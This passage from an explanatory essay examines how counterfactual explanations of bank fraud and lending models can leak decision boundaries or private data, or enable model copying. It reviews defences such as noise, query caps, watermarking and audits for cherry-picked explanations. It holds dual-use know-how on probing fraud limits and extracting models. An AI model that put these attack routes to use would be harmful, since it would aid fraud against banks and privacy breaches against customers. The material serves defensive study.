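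Both experiments suggest that differential privacy can remove most of what counterfactuals add to a copying attack. An applicant may still benefit, because they need only one reachable application that gets approved, while a copier needs to know where the boundary runs. But visible noise doesn't necessarily hinder copying. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test on image explanations in which a simple disturbance changed the accuracy of the stolen copies by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.

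### Choosing who gets the full explanation

The bank can give the £499 figure to its own engineers, an auditor or a court, and tell the person at the checkout only how to confirm the payment. It can also give the figure to customers who have proved their identity. Checking identity is the only design that distinguishes the cardholder from a thief when both send the same payment. But honest people who can't prove their identity don't get the figure, and the check doesn't help when the dishonest person is the real customer, such as a loan applicant who intends to lie about their income.

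A full explanation can reveal private information if someone else sees it after it reaches the right person. Suppose a snooper knows the made-up lender's rule and sees a neighbour's letter saying that £3,600 more income and £4,800 more savings would have been just enough. Those changes are worth 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.48 = 3 points, so the neighbour's application scored 7. If the snooper also knows that the neighbour earns £10,000, the savings must be £10,000.

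Oksuz and colleagues describe a more elaborate attack by Luo and colleagues, which used SHAP explanations. The attacker first submitted data for invented customers to learn how their details affected the explanations, then used a real customer's explanation to infer that person's private details. The attack worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and didn't require the customer's data to be in the training set.

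A service that gives out full explanations should encrypt them, restrict access to them, record who opens them and set a date for deleting them. Oksuz and colleagues classify access and retention controls as proposals because the research they survey hasn't tested how well these controls stop attacks.

### Limiting numbers and timing

A cap on explanations can be much stricter than a cap on decisions. A cardholder who makes ten payments a day, for example, rarely needs all ten explained. The cap works best with rounding, because an attacker needs several rounded answers to learn what one exact answer can reveal.

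The service could also watch for people who seem to be probing the model, as PRADA does to detect attempts to copy a model. But copying attacks that use counterfactuals can look like ordinary use, and detection casts suspicion on some honest people, such as a mortgage broker who submits many similar applications for different clients.

Delaying part of an explanation works better for fraud checks than for credit decisions. A bank could tell the customer immediately how to confirm a payment, and reveal the price limit a week later. By then, the real cardholder will often have reported a stolen card, although a gang with thousands of cards could still use the limit on the next one. A loan applicant with a false payslip can wait for the rest of the explanation. The survey doesn't list delays among its defences, so the case for them rests on reasoning about what thieves can do in a week.

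### Marking explanations to catch copies

Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, accept that some people will copy a model, and they try to help its owner prove it. Their method makes a small, carefully chosen change to each counterfactual before the customer sees it, and the owner keeps the unmarked version. A copy trained on the marked counterfactuals should become unusually confident about them. To check a suspect model, the owner submits both versions and tests statistically whether the model gives the marked ones higher probabilities.

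The researchers tested this on 1,800 copied models, two-thirds of which had used marked counterfactuals. The tests covered four datasets and three ways of generating counterfactuals. They report an average F1 score of about 0.89, with scores for particular combinations ranging from 0.52 to 1.00. A high F1 score requires catching most of the copies that used marked counterfactuals with few false alarms. However, a test that flagged every model would score 0.80, which is only about 0.09 below the reported average and well above the lowest score.

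Without a correction for false alarms, the test in one setting flagged 48 of 50 models that hadn't used the counterfactuals. With the correction at full strength, it flagged none of them and still detected every model that had used the counterfactuals. Those 50 models were also copies, made from decisions alone, so an attacker who never uses the explanations escapes the watermark.

The marks did little harm to honest users. The share of counterfactuals that reversed the decision fell by about 1.3% on average, and the distance from the original input grew by about 1.6%. In the worst case, about 6% of the counterfactuals stopped working, but a lender could catch these by testing every marked counterfactual before sending it. The marks also survived further training of the copy. When the researchers deleted about 60% of each copy's connections, the test still identified more than 75% of the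 copies.

A watermark can't prevent copying. To detect a copy, the owner needs to query the suspect model and see its probabilities, which is realistic if a competitor sells access to it. The bank can't do this if a thief keeps the copy on a laptop and uses it to choose purchases.

### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways attackers get explanations, and no single defence blocks all of them. The table applies their analysis to the bank.

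| Route | Example | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service gives it to the attacker | A thief asks why a payment failed | Less detailed explanations, and limits for each verified person | Protecting only the model's scores |
| The attacker works it out from the model's answers | A thief tries several prices | Query limits, less detailed scores, and a model that is harder to copy | Blurring or withholding explanations |
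| Somebody else's explanation leaks | A thief reads a customer's email | Encryption, restricted access and early deletion | Query limits |
| An insider has privileged access | An employee copies internal test results | Tighter access to models and training data, including for auditors | Controls on the customer service |
| The owner publishes a general description | The bank releases a simplified version of its model | Testing it for leaks before release | Any later control on queries |

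Because of the second route, a service can't protect itself just by switching off its explanations. An attacker can still search using only the service's decisions, and the approved input they end up with is a counterfactual. A more capable attacker can train a rough copy of the model and compute explanations from that. In one set of attacks in the survey, by Yan and colleagues, explanations that the attackers derived themselves gave them part of the advantage that official ones did.

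Withholding explanations still slows attackers down, but if a service doesn't limit queries, they can use a search program to find out why it refuses people. Few honest customers will do that to learn why their bank refused them, so they are mostly the ones who go without an explanation.

### Explanations for the owner alone

An owner can also use a model's explanations to repair it, without showing them to anyone outside. The bank could do this before releasing a new fraud model:

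1. Take past frauds that the model correctly blocks, and ask the model for the smallest change that would have got each one approved.
2. Submit each changed payment to the model, and discard those it still blocks.
3. Ask fraud investigators which of the remaining payments would still be fraudulent. These are the model's mistakes.
4. Retrain the model on them or add another check, then start again from the first step.

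In the console example, the first round would reveal the £499 purchase. If the bank responded by counting everything bought with a card in 24 hours, the second round might produce a counterfactual that spreads the purchases over three days.

The owner has large advantages in this work because it can make as many queries as it likes, knows which past payments were fraudulent, and loses nothing when a suggested change fails. Self-explanations that are right only a third of the time frustrate customers, but they give good test cases to an engineer who checks every one. Developers have already used explanations privately to reduce chatbots' wrong refusals, as Yuan and colleagues did with trigger words.

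To stay ahead of attackers, the owner has to find nearly all the weaknesses that they would find. Suppose it has repaired a share c of them, and attackers independently discover k of the original weaknesses. The chance that at least one still works is:

1 − cᵏ

If the bank has repaired 90% of the weaknesses and attackers discover ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one still works. The bank would have to repair about 99% to bring this down to 10%. The calculation is too pessimistic if the bank searches in the same way as the attackers, because it will tend to find the same weaknesses first.

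Repairs also have to fix the cause of a weakness. Lowering the limit from £499 to £399 removes one counterfactual but creates another, and it blocks more honest customers. Counting the day's purchases removes a whole set of related counterfactuals. The bank has to finish the repairs before release and repeat the search after each update, because retraining can create new weaknesses. It must also guard the list of weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed, because an insider who took it would have a better guide to committing fraud than any explanation the bank might give a customer.

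This design should come before the others, because each weakness the owner repairs makes later explanations safer to release. But the customer whose payment the bank blocked still learns nothing from it. An owner who discovers that the model discriminates could also keep quiet about it, which is a reason to give auditors the same explanations.

### Telling part of the truth

A bank can honestly stay silent about why it blocked a payment, by saying "we don't discuss individual fraud checks", or give a coarse explanation, by saying that a lower price would have gone through. But if the real limit is £499 and the bank says that £550 would have gone through, its explanation is false, and misleading thieves as well as the customer doesn't excuse that.

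Whether a blurred explanation is true depends on its wording. If the actual limit is higher than £450, a service can truthfully say that £450 would have gone through, but not that it is the most that would have. Adding noise can also make an explanation false unintentionally. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the explanation offers a changed picture of a handwritten 9 as something the model would classify as a 5, but the model classifies it as a 4. The paper presents this as successful protection because it blurs the boundary for attackers. It would also mislead anyone who relied on the explanation, so a service that adds noise should resubmit each counterfactual to the model and discard any that don't produce the stated result.

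An explanation can contain only true statements and still deceive by leaving others out. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man, even though that is only one change and he has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes.

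They define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available by the provider's true measure of quality. By this definition, a lender that secretly drops advice about empty savings accounts is also cherry-picking, even if it does so to prevent gaming. The lender can avoid this by including the restriction in its stated procedure before it explains any decisions.

Cherry-picking is hard to detect because the provider can choose the measure after seeing the counterfactuals. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. One counterfactual changes two things, so that she earns €28,000 and is a man. Another changes three, so that she earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is 31. The first is better by number of changes, but the second is slightly closer by straight-line distance after rescaling (1.025 compared with 1.044). A lender that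 wants to hide the role of gender can look at both, present the second and claim that it has always used straight-line distance.

Hinns and colleagues tested what auditors could detect with different levels of access. They used a model trained on the Adult income data and a provider who avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with full access to the stated procedure can rerun it and look for better counterfactuals that the provider passed over. This worked on the first ten cases when the stated measure was distance. When the measure was the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the same ten cases, because many counterfactuals tied. Checking 100 cases revealed eight where the provider had passed over a better counterfactual. At that rate, an auditor who picked ten cases at random would miss the problem about 43% of the time,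 and would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding it.

An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine how a randomised search runs. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations looked better. Changing the seeds often affected quality more than cherry-picking did, so quality scores do not prove whether explanations were cherry-picked.

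Someone who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting that the lender has misdescribed its model, even if many customers pool their explanations. A small exception is when the lender claims to use a simple model. For instance, a linear rule can't reward higher incomes for women and penalise them for men, so a set of explanations implying both would show that the lender's claim was false.

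Even a perfect rerun proves only that the explanation could have come from the stated procedure. The provider may have tried 20 procedures and reported the most flattering one. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that the provider fix the measure of quality, the features that may change and the random seeds in advance. It should also state the amount of searching in steps instead of minutes, because a faster computer does more in a minute. When the procedure involves chance, they suggest combining results from several seeds. They also want regulators to agree on standards for whole industries such as banking, so that a lender can't pick the measure that suits it.

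Language models make this harder because they can write a different explanation each time someone asks. A company could generate 20 explanations of a refusal and send the customer the least embarrassing one, without saying anything false. To rule this out, it would have to fix the prompt and settings beforehand, send the first explanation that passes a declared test, and keep the discarded ones for an auditor. Under these rules, the company can still withhold the £499 figure from customers, as long as it says that it withholds exact limits and the auditor can see them.
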